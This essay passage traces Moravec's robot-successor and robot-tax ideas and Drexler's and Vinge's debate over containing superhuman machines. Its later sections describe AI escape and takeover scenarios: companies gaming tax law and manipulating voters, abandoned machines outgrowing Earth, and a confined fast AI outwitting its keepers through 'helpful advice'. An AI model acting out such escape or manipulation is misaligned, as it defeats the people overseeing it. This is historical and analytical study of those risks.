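
| Position | What follows for machine successors |
|---|---|
| The right computation produces consciousness, whatever machine performs it | The successors could be conscious, and something like Moravec's future would have to be faced |
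| A computer could imitate the brain's behaviour without being conscious | Machines could take over with nobody aware inside them |
| The brain does something that no computation can imitate | Computers never achieve real understanding, and people stay in charge |

Penrose connected the second position with the philosopher John Searle and wrote that, if it was true, consciousness on Earth would end up "ruled by insentient robots". Once the last people had gone, this would be Good's zombie world. Penrose himself held the third position, the only one of the three that limits what computers can do. Machines that find new mathematics for themselves therefore count against it, though someone who shares his view can still deny that they understand what they have found. The second position is a more lasting problem for Moravec because it predicts no such limit and allows that a successor could surpass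 people at everything and still feel nothing.

Platt reports that Moravec replied by asking how anybody could prove that a robot isn't conscious if it says it is and seems to be. Nobody can, but what the robot says and how it seems don't prove that it is conscious either. This uncertainty might be a sensible reason to treat a robot politely, but it is a weak reason for a person to give up a working brain.

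### Weizenbaum and *Mein Kampf*

On 1 February 1990, Weizenbaum attacked *Mind Children* in a lecture at Klagenfurt in Austria. In *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage*, he called artificial intelligence the "final solution" to the human question, using the Nazis' term for the murder of the Jews. Platt later reported Weizenbaum's complaint that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as Hitler's *Mein Kampf*.

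Weizenbaum doubted that anyone could carry out Moravec's programme, but he feared the idea itself. He had read about 25 reviews of the book and complained that they all missed the point by asking whether the programme was feasible. He worried that if people came to believe that humanity would soon disappear anyway, and that little of value would go with it, a nuclear war might seem less terrible to them. He recalled a seminar with Minsky some twenty years earlier, at which somebody asked those present where their loyalty would lie in a conflict between human beings and intelligence in the universe. Weizenbaum said he was the only one who chose human beings.

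Weizenbaum, whose Jewish family had fled Germany in 1936, explained the comparison in an interview with Bernhard Pörksen in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, which first appeared in German in 2000. He thought Moravec's ideas shared with Nazism a degraded picture of human beings and the dream of a perfect new being, though he did not accuse Moravec of being a Nazi. The Nazis had called Jews vermin, and he thought that calling the brain a "meat machine", as Minsky had, could also destroy people's respect for human life.

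The comparison with Hitler is unfair to Moravec. Hitler picked out people to hate and his followers murdered them, whereas Moravec wanted nobody killed and expected robots to spread because customers chose to buy them. Weizenbaum also gave no evidence that the book had made anyone more callous. He had a stronger argument that Moravec made the end of the human species sound acceptable by locating everything valuable in a pattern that machines could preserve. A reader who accepts that view of value has less reason to object when particular people are lost. Weizenbaum also found it odd to promise that people will be proud when the machines call themselves their successors, since nobody will be left by then to feel proud.

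### Children who outlive the species

When Platt suggested that the machines would cause humanity's demise, Moravec answered, "The robots will be a continuation of us". He said they would not mean human extinction any more than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. He had been less definite the year before in his essay *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), saying that humanity would have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something new, "depending on your point of view".

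The comparison with children holds in that every generation dies and most people take some comfort in what they leave behind. But children do not normally cause their parents' deaths, and human beings remain after the parents have gone. Moravec described to Platt a future in which robot companies go bankrupt and leave machines running unsupervised in space, where they evolve, outstrip everything on Earth and eventually want the planet for themselves. He didn't think humanity would last long after that. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless", but parents killed painlessly by their children would still not think of it as an ordinary change of generations.

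In Platt's account, the robots should keep many human priorities because they develop from human programming, as a child develops from its parents' DNA. Yet Moravec also expected the machines in space to compete with one another. He thought the competition would be fairly benign because fighting wastes energy, but machines that spent resources on their ancestors' priorities could still lose to those that did not. After enough generations, little of the original programming might be left.

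Even a perfectly faithful successor would preserve only what people had made and known, not anyone now living. Uploading might save those who lived until it was available, if Moravec was right about personal identity. Some researchers doubted they would live that long. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*, Brad Leithauser (1989) quotes one who feared belonging to "the last generation to die". Leithauser also suggested that mortality shapes human life so thoroughly that humanity might become extinct on the day people made themselves immortal.

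Moravec told Platt that people were much more likely to be resurrected by robots than by their biological children. In *Mind Children* he imagined a huge computer, made from the matter of a neutron star, that could simulate the Earth's surface atom by atom and run time backwards as well as forwards. Penrose called this "a total misconception", because nobody could learn the present state of the world accurately enough to calculate the past from it. Moravec's own description points to the same difficulty. His simulator makes random choices at key points and produces various plausible histories, so it would generate people who might have lived without being able to tell which of them had.

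Moravec told Platt, in a conversation about comets, diseases and an unstable sun, that by changing themselves in the most fundamental way "we will be able to survive such catastrophes". His "we" covers living people, uploaded people and robots that were never people, but his argument about asteroids supports the hope only for the last two. Their survival would still matter to someone who cares about human culture, because if an asteroid killed everyone, there would otherwise be nobody left to read human books. But a self-sufficient robot colony with a good archive would preserve that culture without replacing anybody on Earth. The danger from asteroids therefore doesn't require machines to replace people, which Moravec expected to happen because of economic competition.

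## Robot industries supporting a retired humanity, 1964 to 1999

Economic competition also creates a problem for the people living while the machines take over. A company that replaces its staff with robots saves their wages, so it can undercut its rivals and still sell to other companies' workers, who have wages to spend. If every company does the same, goods become very cheap, but hardly anybody has the money to buy them.

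Moravec wanted governments to tax the automated companies and pay everyone a pension from birth. His machines would provide for people, like the ones Good described in 1962, but Moravec worked out who would pay and how people might keep control. Other writers had been looking for ways to separate income from work since the 1960s, when machines still had very little intelligence.

### Income as a right

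In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of activists, economists and scientists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on three revolutions they thought were under way. Its members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student leader Tom Hayden. They wrote that nuclear weapons had made war useless for settling conflicts, and that people around the world were demanding full human rights. Most of the memorandum is about the third revolution, "cybernation", their word for combining computers with self-regulating machines.

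The committee argued that Americans got the right to consume mainly by holding a job. People without jobs could buy very little, so businesses made fewer goods and employed fewer people. The country could already produce enough for everybody but had no good way to distribute it. The committee reasoned that "Wealth produced by machines rather than by men is still wealth," and therefore wanted the government to guarantee every person and family an adequate income, whether or not they worked.

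As evidence, the committee noted that output per man-hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, while official unemployment stayed at or above 5.5 per cent. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted jobs, twice the official figure. It reported that a durable machine might cost as little as a third of one year's wages for the worker it replaced. For the transition, it proposed training an extra 100,000 teachers a year, undertaking large public works and building up to a million low-cost homes a year. Two signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, objected in a note that machines would take most of the new conventional jobs as well.

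The sociologist Daniel Bell replied in 1965 that automation had affected only a couple of industries. According to Hughes's *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future* (2003), Bell thought the committee would need to show productivity and unemployment rising together across the whole economy. US unemployment fell below 4 per cent in 1966, so Bell was right about the 1960s. Hughes believed the economy was finally meeting Bell's test in 2003, after the country had lost 2.7 million jobs in two years while productivity grew, but employment had recovered by 2005.

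### Shares for everybody

James Albus, a robotics engineer at the National Bureau of Standards, thought people should own the machines. Albus (1976), in *Peoples' Capitalism*, proposed a national mutual fund that would invest in industry and pay dividends to every citizen. Albus (2011), in *Path to a Better World*, described a later version of the plan in two parts:

1. The Federal Reserve issues credit to local banks so that ordinary citizens can borrow money and put it into approved investment funds. The profits repay the loans, and the citizens receive dividends.
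2. The government withholds part of everyone's pay, taking more from people with high incomes, and turns it into five-year savings bonds. It adjusts the deductions every month according to inflation.

Saving is compulsory because the new credit would otherwise push up prices. A hypothetical borrower who takes out $100,000 at 4 per cent interest and invests it in the fund would gain $3,000 a year if the fund earned 7 per cent, but lose $2,000 if it earned 2 per cent. Making everyone a capitalist would therefore expose everyone to losses in bad years, unless the government covered them.

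Albus did not expect mass unemployment soon. In a paper for a 1981 congressional workshop, printed in *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics*, he argued that there is no fixed amount of work and that building robots would employ millions. An installed robot cost $30,000 to $80,000, which he equated to two to four years of one person's work. With the market growing by 35 per cent a year, he thought robot production would add jobs about as fast as robots removed them.

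His estimate is reasonable only while growth continues, as he acknowledged. At 35 per cent growth, all the robots ever sold come to about four times the current year's sales. If each robot takes three person-years to build and replaces one worker, the new jobs nearly keep up with the lost ones. But if sales level off and each robot lasts ten years, ten robots will be at work for every one sold that year, and robot-building will provide only three jobs for every ten workers replaced.

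Albus thought the working week could then shrink to 30, 20 or even 10 hours. If everyone owned the equivalent of one or two robots, everyone would be financially independent, and robots could support an "everypersons' aristocracy". He expected automatic factories to make parts for more automatic factories, so the price of robots would fall rapidly. Someone who owned a single robot would then pay less for goods but earn less from renting it out, because anybody could buy a robot for very little.

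Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who had helped write the planning program for the early mobile robot Shakey, argued in "Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income" (1984) that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil. He thought people should welcome this, since most of them would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. In his view, they feared it because they need an income, which a government could supply by other means, and because many also rely on their work for a sense of their own worth.

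In "If Uploads Come First", Robin Hanson would leave ownership to the stock market. According to Hughes, Hanson expected competition from uploaded minds to leave nearly everyone unemployed or on subsistence wages, but in a society so rich that even a small, varied portfolio of shares would keep its owner comfortable. People who owned no shares when the uploads arrived would not benefit. Hanson, an economist whom Hughes calls a libertarian, nevertheless conceded that if voters insisted on protecting such people, politicians would do better to tax uploads and share out the money than to ban them. This fallback is close to Moravec's tax.

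### A pension from birth

Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, expected trouble to start with universal robots, machines that can be reprogrammed to do many physical jobs. After four generations of improvement, they would have the general competence of humans. Long before that, he thought, robots would run the farms and factories, and most people would earn a living by amusing one another.

Moravec saw that people would run out of money under this arrangement. A musician can buy food today partly because farm and factory workers buy music. Once robots replace those workers, the musician's money still goes to the food companies but doesn't come back, because robots don't buy music. At what he called "the ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

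Shareholders would prevent this extreme, since they would still collect dividends and spend them. But everyone else would then live by serving the owners, as townspeople once lived by serving the landed gentry. Moravec doubted that a majority with plenty of free time and the vote would put up with a hereditary class of people who did no work. He knew of Albus's plan to give all citizens shares in automated industry, but suggested that the United States could reach universal coverage through Social Security, the pension system it already had:

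1. The large generation born after the Second World War retires, and too few workers remain to pay for its pensions.
2. The government makes up the shortfall from general taxes, which include taxes on companies.
3. As robots replace more workers, it lowers the retirement age and pays the additional pensions from taxes on robot industries.
4. It keeps lowering the age until people retire at birth.

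Moravec repeated the scheme in *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999), in a passage that Hughes quotes. Governments could call the payments something else, but he liked "pension" because he was describing the retirement of "the entire original-model human race". Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* quotes him as saying of redistribution, "Despite my free-market reflexes, I think this is the only answer." He thought higher pay for harder work was pointless if nobody could match the machines however hard they worked.

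The plan is politically clever because no step requires a vote to abolish work. A government that has lowered the retirement age from 65 to 60 can lower it again when it has the money. But the pension would then depend on taxing robot companies, which would be unusually free to move.

### What a robot tax could pay

All the numbers in this example are invented. A country has 100 million people, and its robot companies produce goods and services worth $10 trillion a year. The government takes 40 per cent, or $4 trillion, and pays every person $40,000. The companies use the other $6 trillion for machinery, research and payments to shareholders.

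The government could extend retirement to everyone gradually, lowering the retirement age as automated output grew. Paying $40,000 each to 20 million people over 65 would take $800 billion, which is 40 per cent of an automated output of $2 trillion. At the same share, an automated output of $4.5 trillion would support everyone over 45, say 45 million people. The government could lower the retirement age to birth once automated output reached $10 trillion.

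Suppose a small country with a million people and no industry offers the companies a tax rate of 1 per cent. The companies need no trained workers, so they can go almost anywhere, and half of the production moves there.

| Case | Taxed output | Tax rate | Revenue | Pension per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large country before the move | $10 trillion | 40% | $4 trillion | $40,000 |
| Large country after half the production leaves | $5 trillion | 40% | $2 trillion | $20,000 |
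| Small country after the move | $5 trillion | 1% | $50 billion | $50,000 |
| Large country if it keeps all the production by matching the 1% rate | $10 trillion | 1% | $100 billion | $1,000 |

The small country can tax the companies very little and still make its people richer than the large country's people ever were. If the large country tries to match that low tax, its people get $1,000 a year each. The companies would also have far fewer customers who could pay, which is the problem the pension was supposed to solve. No single company has a reason to prevent this by volunteering to pay more tax.

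Moravec knew that companies would leave places that taxed them heavily. He thought this would teach communities to expect less. He also saw an opportunity for poor countries, which could attract robot industries without first educating a workforce. He told Blair that international rules from a body like the United Nations or the World Bank could protect countries that couldn't protect themselves. He also told him that a robot company would have to pay taxes to the people of whatever country it settled in. A minimum tax rate agreed by all countries would fix the problem in the example, though the small country would have to give up $50,000 per person to join.

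Albus's plan works better if factories move to avoid tax, because a citizen who owns part of a robot factory receives the same dividend wherever it is, or a larger one if the move lowers its tax. But people cannot sell Moravec's pension or lose it in a bad investment. A government could combine the two plans by investing some of the tax in shares while it still had companies to tax.

### Keeping the companies obedient

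Under either plan people would depend on companies much cleverer than themselves. Moravec expected the main job of voters in the twenty-first century to be protecting their retirement benefits, and in *The Age of Robots* he proposed several controls:

1. Only human beings may vote, so they continue to write the tax laws.
2. Engineers build the laws into the minds of the companies.
3. Law-abiding companies act together against any company that goes wrong.
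4. Antitrust rules limit collusion and make overgrown companies split into competing ones.
5. Companies may not sell people the power to cause serious harm.
6. Anyone who wants to exceed broad human limits must leave Earth.

Moravec had few qualms about denying machines the vote. He thought that keeping people enslaved takes force and constant vigilance because they inherit needs of their own. Engineers, he argued, can build a robot that enjoys serving, much as evolution produced the worker castes of social insects. This is a reasonable answer to Wiener's example of the clever Greek slave, who had wishes of his own before his enslavement, but it depends on engineers knowing how to make a machine enjoy exactly what they intend.

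Moravec had a rough design for this. Very powerful programs would reason about the world and make a company's plans, but much simpler ones would determine which outcomes it found desirable. Voters could require these simpler programs to contain a long equivalent of Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the rules that make the robots in his stories protect and obey people. Moravec suggested including perhaps all of company law, along with human rights and weightings to settle conflicts between rules. A company built this way would have no desire to cheat and would be "happy to die" to stay within the law. He expected it sometimes to find "creative interpretations" of the laws, so people would need to tune them for a while until they worked as intended.

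The rule about leaving Earth applies to people who want to turn themselves into extensible robots. Moravec feared that some people would do this secretly if governments banned it, and that transformed people might trample the planet if governments allowed it freely. As a compromise, he proposed letting people improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human bounds. Anyone who wanted more would give up their vote, pension, police protection and right to live on Earth in return for enough money to set up a comfortable home in space. Voters might let such a person leave behind a copy that had been psychologically altered to prefer staying.

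### "It is unstable"

The robot companies would be programmed to obey the law and pay their taxes, but also to compete with one another. Present-day businesses in that position look for loopholes, and in 1995 Platt asked Moravec whether robot companies would also steal from each other and cheat on their taxes.

Moravec admitted that a malfunction could always produce a rogue company. He repeated that other companies would have to suppress it, economically or by force, and that antitrust clauses would break up dangerously large companies. Platt objected that these were more rules for robots that had already broken the first set, and that the system still seemed fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people created the system, that writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did, and that the best minds of the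 century would work on them.

Policing by other companies defends well against faults that arise independently. If one company in a hundred develops a fault, the other 99 should be able to deal with it. But engineers would have put the same laws into all hundred, so they would all share the fault of a badly written law. A company that finds a way to avoid tax within the law's wording has not broken any rule that the others recognise, and they may well copy it. Competition makes this worse, since a company that declines to use the loophole pays more tax than its rivals and may go out of business.

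People would then have to close the loophole themselves, which they could do if they noticed it, understood it and still controlled the companies' programs. Wiener had worried in 1960 about machines that people could understand only after the damage was done. A tax scheme designed by a superintelligence seems likely to pose the same problem, since even ordinary company accounts are hard to follow.

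Moravec also expected companies to compete for customers by building increasingly accurate models of human psychology and manipulating people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He presented this as part of selling things and did not fully deal with the danger it posed. The customers would also be voters, and he expected tax to be a company's biggest expense. A company that could persuade people to want a new product could presumably persuade them to want a lower tax rate, which might save it much more than it would earn from the product.

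A law against political persuasion would be hard to write. Moravec told Platt that household robots would eventually explain to their owners why they should not do something they wanted to do, and that a robot would do this "because it loves you". If an owner asks such a robot how to vote, it must either answer or refuse, and its manufacturer has an interest in which it does. People could lose control of their lives even if the robots were honest, as they do in Williamson's "With Folded Hands", where the robots sincerely try to protect them.

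Human control might therefore become a formality. According to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), people in *Robot* own the companies "only nominally", and Moravec mused that people might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets. They could live comfortably without deciding how much was spent on them.

### The idle rich

Platt also reported critics who feared that robots would leave permanently unemployed people without purpose, which was the psychological half of Nilsson's problem. Moravec replied in *The Age of Robots* that people had evolved for a fairly idle life. In a good climate, hunter-gatherers could pick berries or catch fish for an afternoon and eat for several days. He thought civilisation had turned hard work, once an emergency measure, into a daily routine that made people ill. A robot economy would return people to something like that earlier life, and he called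 the result "paradise with plumbing".

His modern examples were Switzerland and the oil states of the Persian Gulf. In Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, oil wealth gave citizens free health care, free education, and either undemanding government jobs or welfare, and most of them seemed content. Switzerland was peaceful and prosperous, and still produced outstanding people in every field.

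Neither comparison supports Moravec very well. Most Swiss citizens work, as he noted, so Switzerland shows at most that people can be happy in comfortable jobs. The Gulf states are closer to what he had in mind, but many of their citizens also have jobs, even if undemanding ones. Foreign workers do the work he intended for robots, and they would probably give a different account of life in a leisured society. Wealthy families are a better example, and Moravec mentioned that they often produce generations of contented heirs. But an heir can still make a difference in business or politics, which would be much harder if machines did both better.

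Moravec also answered that people would choose different lives. Cheap goods and good communications would let them leave the big cities and form "tribes", some of which would be scattered around the world and meet only through computer networks. Some would imitate an earlier period, as the Amish do, and others would pursue pleasure, wisdom or religion further than anyone had before. The Triple Revolution committee had hoped that people would turn to teaching and learning. Many people might find enough purpose in such things, since very few work only because the world would otherwise lack what they make.

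Moravec could also be too quick to see humanity's retirement starting. In 1995 he told Platt that European unemployment was about 15 per cent and that this would essentially never reverse. By 2023, the European Union's rate had fallen to about 6 per cent. Moravec said "they'll get used to it" when Platt asked about people who did not want this kind of progress at all.

### Pushed into space

Moravec expected that even if all the controls on Earth worked, they would drive the most dangerous activity into space. Large or hazardous plants on Earth would face high taxes, while competition would force companies to do enormous amounts of research. Space offered sunlight, raw materials and room for risky experiments. A company could send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, let it grow into a research station and have it radio its results home.

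Moravec regarded the distance from Earth as a safety measure. He wrote that self-improving superintelligence was too dangerous for Earth, but could grow in space for a very long time before it had much effect on the galaxy. A station that still belonged to a company on Earth would keep that company's laws and concerns, but companies would sometimes fail, leaving nobody in charge of their stations. Moravec described the result to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

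In *The Age of Robots* he used the name "Exes" for both these abandoned machines and the people who had given up their humanity. Exes that had been people would have no compulsory laws from the start, while those that had been companies would still have the laws engineers had built into them. These laws would matter less and less, because they dealt with humans and taxes, which the former companies would seldom encounter, and because the former companies would keep redesigning themselves without voters approving the changes.

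Moravec expected the Exes to value a reputation for honesty, because they would live a very long time and remember everyone they had dealt with. He thought former companies would probably keep much of company law, and former people would remain decent. But this concern for reputation would protect only those who had something to trade. Moravec also wrote that an entity that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably be "eaten", its material and energy used for another's goals, and that this might happen routinely to people who left Earth too late.

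Retired people on Earth would be in an even weaker position, because they would have agreed not to keep up. Moravec suggested extending the police clauses so that law-abiding companies would defend the planet, but he also expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's tame economy. If Earth's defenders and the Exes started out equal in strength, and the defenders doubled theirs every two years while the Exes doubled theirs every year, the Exes would be 1,024 times stronger after 20 years. The rules that make the companies safe for people may also slow them down, and a government that relaxed those rules to strengthen its defences would bring the danger back to Earth.

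The retirement is therefore temporary by Moravec's own account. In 1993 he predicted that it would come around 2050 and that the Exes would grow from about 2100 onwards. He gave no date for the takeover of Earth that he described to Platt. The pension might support several generations in great comfort, but it would not save the species.

Moravec also suggested how the retired humans might survive afterwards. Blair printed the interview with a passage from Moravec's next book, in which an expanding region of pure computation absorbs and memorises everything it reaches. Living things inside might continue as simulations without noticing any change, and Moravec thought they would be "more secure in their existence" as valued parts of such powerful minds. They would have no vote, and nothing to bargain with if the minds lost interest in them.

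## Drexler and Vinge on keeping superhuman machines safe, 1986 to 1993

Moravec's defenders of the Earth would probably fall behind the machines in space. In *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler had already proposed that people keep a defence ahead by using superhumanly fast machines to design it before anybody else could build the weapons. Seven years later, Vernor Vinge replied that people could not keep such machines under control.

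### Assemblers and automated engineers

Drexler's main subject was molecular nanotechnology, manufacturing with machines small enough to handle individual molecules. Its basic tool would be the assembler, a programmable molecular machine that builds almost any structure from simpler chemicals. Drexler imagined an assembler that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion. He expected such machines to provide cheap food and shelter, repair damaged cells and let people live in good health indefinitely. But they could also make weapons that spread like germs, and a state that no longer needed workers or soldiers might get rid of most of its population.

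Drexler thought artificial intelligence would affect how soon all this arrived. He expected computers to take over engineering, turning a broad specification into a detailed design with little or no human help. A system that did this a million times faster than human engineers would speed up the development of both cures and weapons.

Drexler distinguished technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds. A technical system could excel at engineering without being able to hold a conversation. It would be narrower than Good's machine, which had to surpass people in every intellectual activity. But because designing computers is engineering, technical AI might be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

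Many people doubted the chemistry. A critique in Whole Earth Review (1990) referred to a "cult of Nanotechnology" and compared Drexler's book to a manifesto. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, lists the physicist Richard Jones, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley and the Royal Society among his later critics, and reports his reply that they had misunderstood him. Drexler said in a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2015) that *Engines of Creation* had used a less conservative standard of proof than *Nanosystems*, his later technical book. However, his safety argument does not depend entirely on assemblers, because a very fast automated engineer could also design dangerous things that ordinary factories could make.

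### Why Drexler thought a ban would fail

Drexler considered several ways to stop the research and rejected them all. He argued that if individual researchers refused to take part, others would carry on, and that if a movement stopped the research in the democracies, it would only give the lead to a more repressive state.

Drexler thought a worldwide treaty was more promising but almost impossible to enforce. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and large installations, so inspectors know what to look for. But biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing leads to AI, and each step has medical, military or commercial uses, so Drexler saw no natural place to stop. No one could be sure, either, that "some hacker in a basement" was not close to a breakthrough. One power could try to suppress the research by force, but it would have to conquer countries with nuclear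 weapons, watch the whole world forever and refrain from doing the research itself.

Drexler's argument is better than Cade's or Moravec's because he explains why an agreement would be hard to check even if every government wanted one. It is strongest if a small group with modest equipment can build the machine, because inspectors would again have something to look for if the work took an enormous computer.

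Drexler also doubted that the two sides in the Cold War could stay in balance. An automated engineer working at a million times human speed would do more than 2,700 years' work in a day, so a lag of a single day might be fatal. He thought joint development with the Soviet Union more practical than it sounded, because engineers share the language of mathematics and the two countries had already flown a joint space mission. But sharing the technology would arm both sides without giving either a defence. He compared them to two gunmen with guns drawn, equal in power, where whoever shoots first can remove the threat from the other.

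### Active shields

Drexler therefore wanted a defence that nobody could use to attack, which he called an active shield. One example was a system in space that detects missiles, determines whether they are part of a first strike and, if so, tries to destroy them. Its builders would make it fire only at very large flights of missiles, so no country could use it to keep another out of space. They could also make it unable to tell the two sides apart. No general would give it daily orders, and Drexler compared it to a sea or a mountain range that gives both sides some protection.

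Drexler's shield can only destroy missiles in flight, unlike the computer in Jones's *Colossus*, which can destroy cities. That limit is harder to apply to nanotechnology. A shield against microscopic weapons would have to search for them almost everywhere, perhaps inside people's bodies, and whoever defined "weapon" for it would have great power over everyone it protected.

Drexler thought the democracies could build such shields if they kept a comfortable lead. They would do the early work in sealed laboratories, which let information out but not assemblers, and use assemblers with built-in limits. Meanwhile, automated engineers would work out what weapons were possible and how to stop them. Working a million times faster than humans, they would do a million years' engineering in one year. He thought this might be enough to design a reliable shield "against all physically possible threats".

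Drexler found encouragement in immune systems and police forces, which usually succeed because they fight on home ground with supplies and allies nearby. But they fail quite often, and while an immune system's failure kills one animal, a single failure of a planetary shield might kill everyone. If a shield stopped 99.9 per cent of attacks and there were 1,000 independent attacks, the chance that at least one got through would be about 63 per cent. A million years of design work might produce a much better shield, provided the work did not depend on slow experiments.

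The democracies would also have to build the shield without provoking a war. Drexler recommended open institutions with stable aims, inspection of key components and perhaps a role for the Soviet Union. He expected that opponents who kept control of their own territory would see no advantage in attacking. In the previous chapter, however, he had predicted that the leading power would gain an overwhelming military advantage and probably use it to stop anyone catching up. Soviet planners might well have believed that prediction despite his reassurance.

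Like Fredkin, Drexler wanted advanced machines to protect people from other people's machines, and he added a plan for doing so. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits his book with the first discussion of safeguards for self-replicating molecular machines.

In a 1990 afterword, Drexler said he had overemphasized runaway accidents and that the danger was deliberate abuse. He argued that a simple replicator designed to work in a vat of special chemicals could no more survive in the wild than a car could refuel itself from tree sap. He also now believed that serious development should start soon, because an early start with poor tools would mean slower progress and more time for debate.

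Good had called for the "early construction" of his machine without giving any such reason. Drexler's reason is sensible, but starting early can also bring the weapons sooner. Suppose a project that starts in 1990 takes 30 years, while one that starts in 2010 takes only 15 because the tools are better. The earlier project gives people twice as long to debate the technology once work is under way, but it produces the weapons in 2020 instead of 2025. Drexler was writing here about nanotechnology, and later writers argued over whether nanotechnology or AI should come first.

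### Vinge's Singularity

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, first put the idea into print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, as a problem for science-fiction writers. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "a kind of singularity", and what lay beyond would be as hard to see as the centre of a black hole. To keep the world intelligible, a writer who set a story more than a century ahead would have to include a nuclear war that prevented such machines. Good had most likely wanted his machine to prevent nuclear war. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes the passage, together with Vinge's recollection that he had first used the term on a panel in 1982.

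Von Neumann had used the word "singularity" before Vinge. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge himself used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which intelligence greater than human makes the future unpredictable.

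Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the full argument at a NASA symposium in March of that year. Its main steps are these:

1. Superhuman intelligence could arrive by several routes. Engineers might build a conscious computer, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might become so closely linked to computers that each pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.
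2. Superhuman minds would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds at ever shorter intervals.
3. Bans would fail, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country which gave it up would only let somebody else have it first.
4. People could not make these minds safe by isolating them or by building rules into them.
5. The results could therefore be very bad, and human extinction is one possibility.

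Vinge took the idea of a runaway in the second step from Good and illustrated it with evolution. Animals adapt largely by natural selection, which tests changes in the real world and is very slow, whereas people can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster. He expected machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds to leave people as far behind as people had left animals. The comparison makes rapid change easier to imagine but, like Good's argument, does not show that each improvement will lead to a bigger one.

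Vinge considered how the Singularity might fail to happen. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority of the participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the power of a human brain. Another minority thought single neurons might be so powerful that computers fell short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If the second group was right, Vinge expected computers to stop improving in the early 2000s, because their design would have become too complicated for people and the machines would not be capable enough to take over the design work. There would be some very powerful machines, perhaps a golden age, and then no further progress.

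Vinge added that there might also be no Singularity if Penrose or Searle was right about machine minds. He conceded more than he had to, because their arguments concern what a computer can do or experience by itself, and a person linked to a computer would still have a human mind.

Vinge thought that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In his view, a machine like Good's would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Unlike those animals, which had no part in designing people, a machine's makers have some influence over its goals. Vinge therefore still had to show that they could not use this influence well enough to stay safe.

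### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

Vinge took Drexler to be proposing Good's machine "with a dose of caution". People would isolate the machine or build rules into it so that they could examine and use its results safely. Vinge thought that isolating it, here called confinement, was "intrinsically impractical".

Vinge asked his readers to imagine being held prisoner at home, with limited information from outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over what the prisoner experiences as years, he could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free, and the masters would have very little time to notice.

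| Time outside | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2,738 years |

If a confined machine thinks a million times faster than a human, it has the equivalent of 19 years to plan its next message while someone outside takes ten minutes to read and answer the last one. Drexler had relied on the same factor of a million to argue that machines could design his shields in time, but that speed also gives a machine time to outwit the people confining it.

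The keepers could pause the machine while they think, an option Vinge does not discuss. If they ran it for one second a day and spent the rest of the day studying its answer, it would have the equivalent of less than twelve days to plan each answer and could not plan while they read. But after a year it would have done less than twelve years' work instead of a million. The keepers would gain safety but give up nearly all of the machine's speed, and a rival who never paused would be far ahead.

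Vinge also assumed that the machine would want to escape, as a human prisoner would, but Samuel had insisted that a machine has no will. Drexler's technical AI might also lack the social skill to persuade someone to release it, since it could know a great deal about molecules and very little about its keepers. This gives Drexler a partial answer to Vinge, though it depends on keeping engineering knowledge separate from knowledge of people. A machine would need both to give advice on preventing a war or distributing a cure.

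A mind that is only faster than a human one is easier to keep safe. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. By "strong superhumanity" he meant a difference in quality, and he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Pausing a strongly superhuman machine does not help its keepers much. Given enough time, they could follow the reasoning of a person who merely thought quickly, but no amount of time would let a dog check a proof.

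The more good a machine is supposed to do, the harder it is to confine. Keepers who ignore its advice are fairly safe from that advice, but they gain nothing from having built the machine. To save anyone, the machine must give answers that change what people do, and it can use those same answers to influence them. Drexler's sealed laboratory has the same weakness if a superintelligence designs the work inside, because the laboratory keeps assemblers in but lets information out.

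### Safe machines in a race

Builders might instead put rules like Asimov's Laws of Robotics into the machine's mind. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

How much this matters depends on how much the rules slow the machine and how far ahead the careful builders are. Suppose the democracies have a two-year lead, but their safe machine works at 80 per cent of the speed of a rival's unrestricted one. If the unrestricted machine needs *T* years to design a shield, the safe one needs 1.25*T*. The democracies finish first if 1.25*T* is less than *T* + 2, so *T* must be less than eight years. If the rules cut the speed to 10 per cent, *T* must be less than about twelve weeks.

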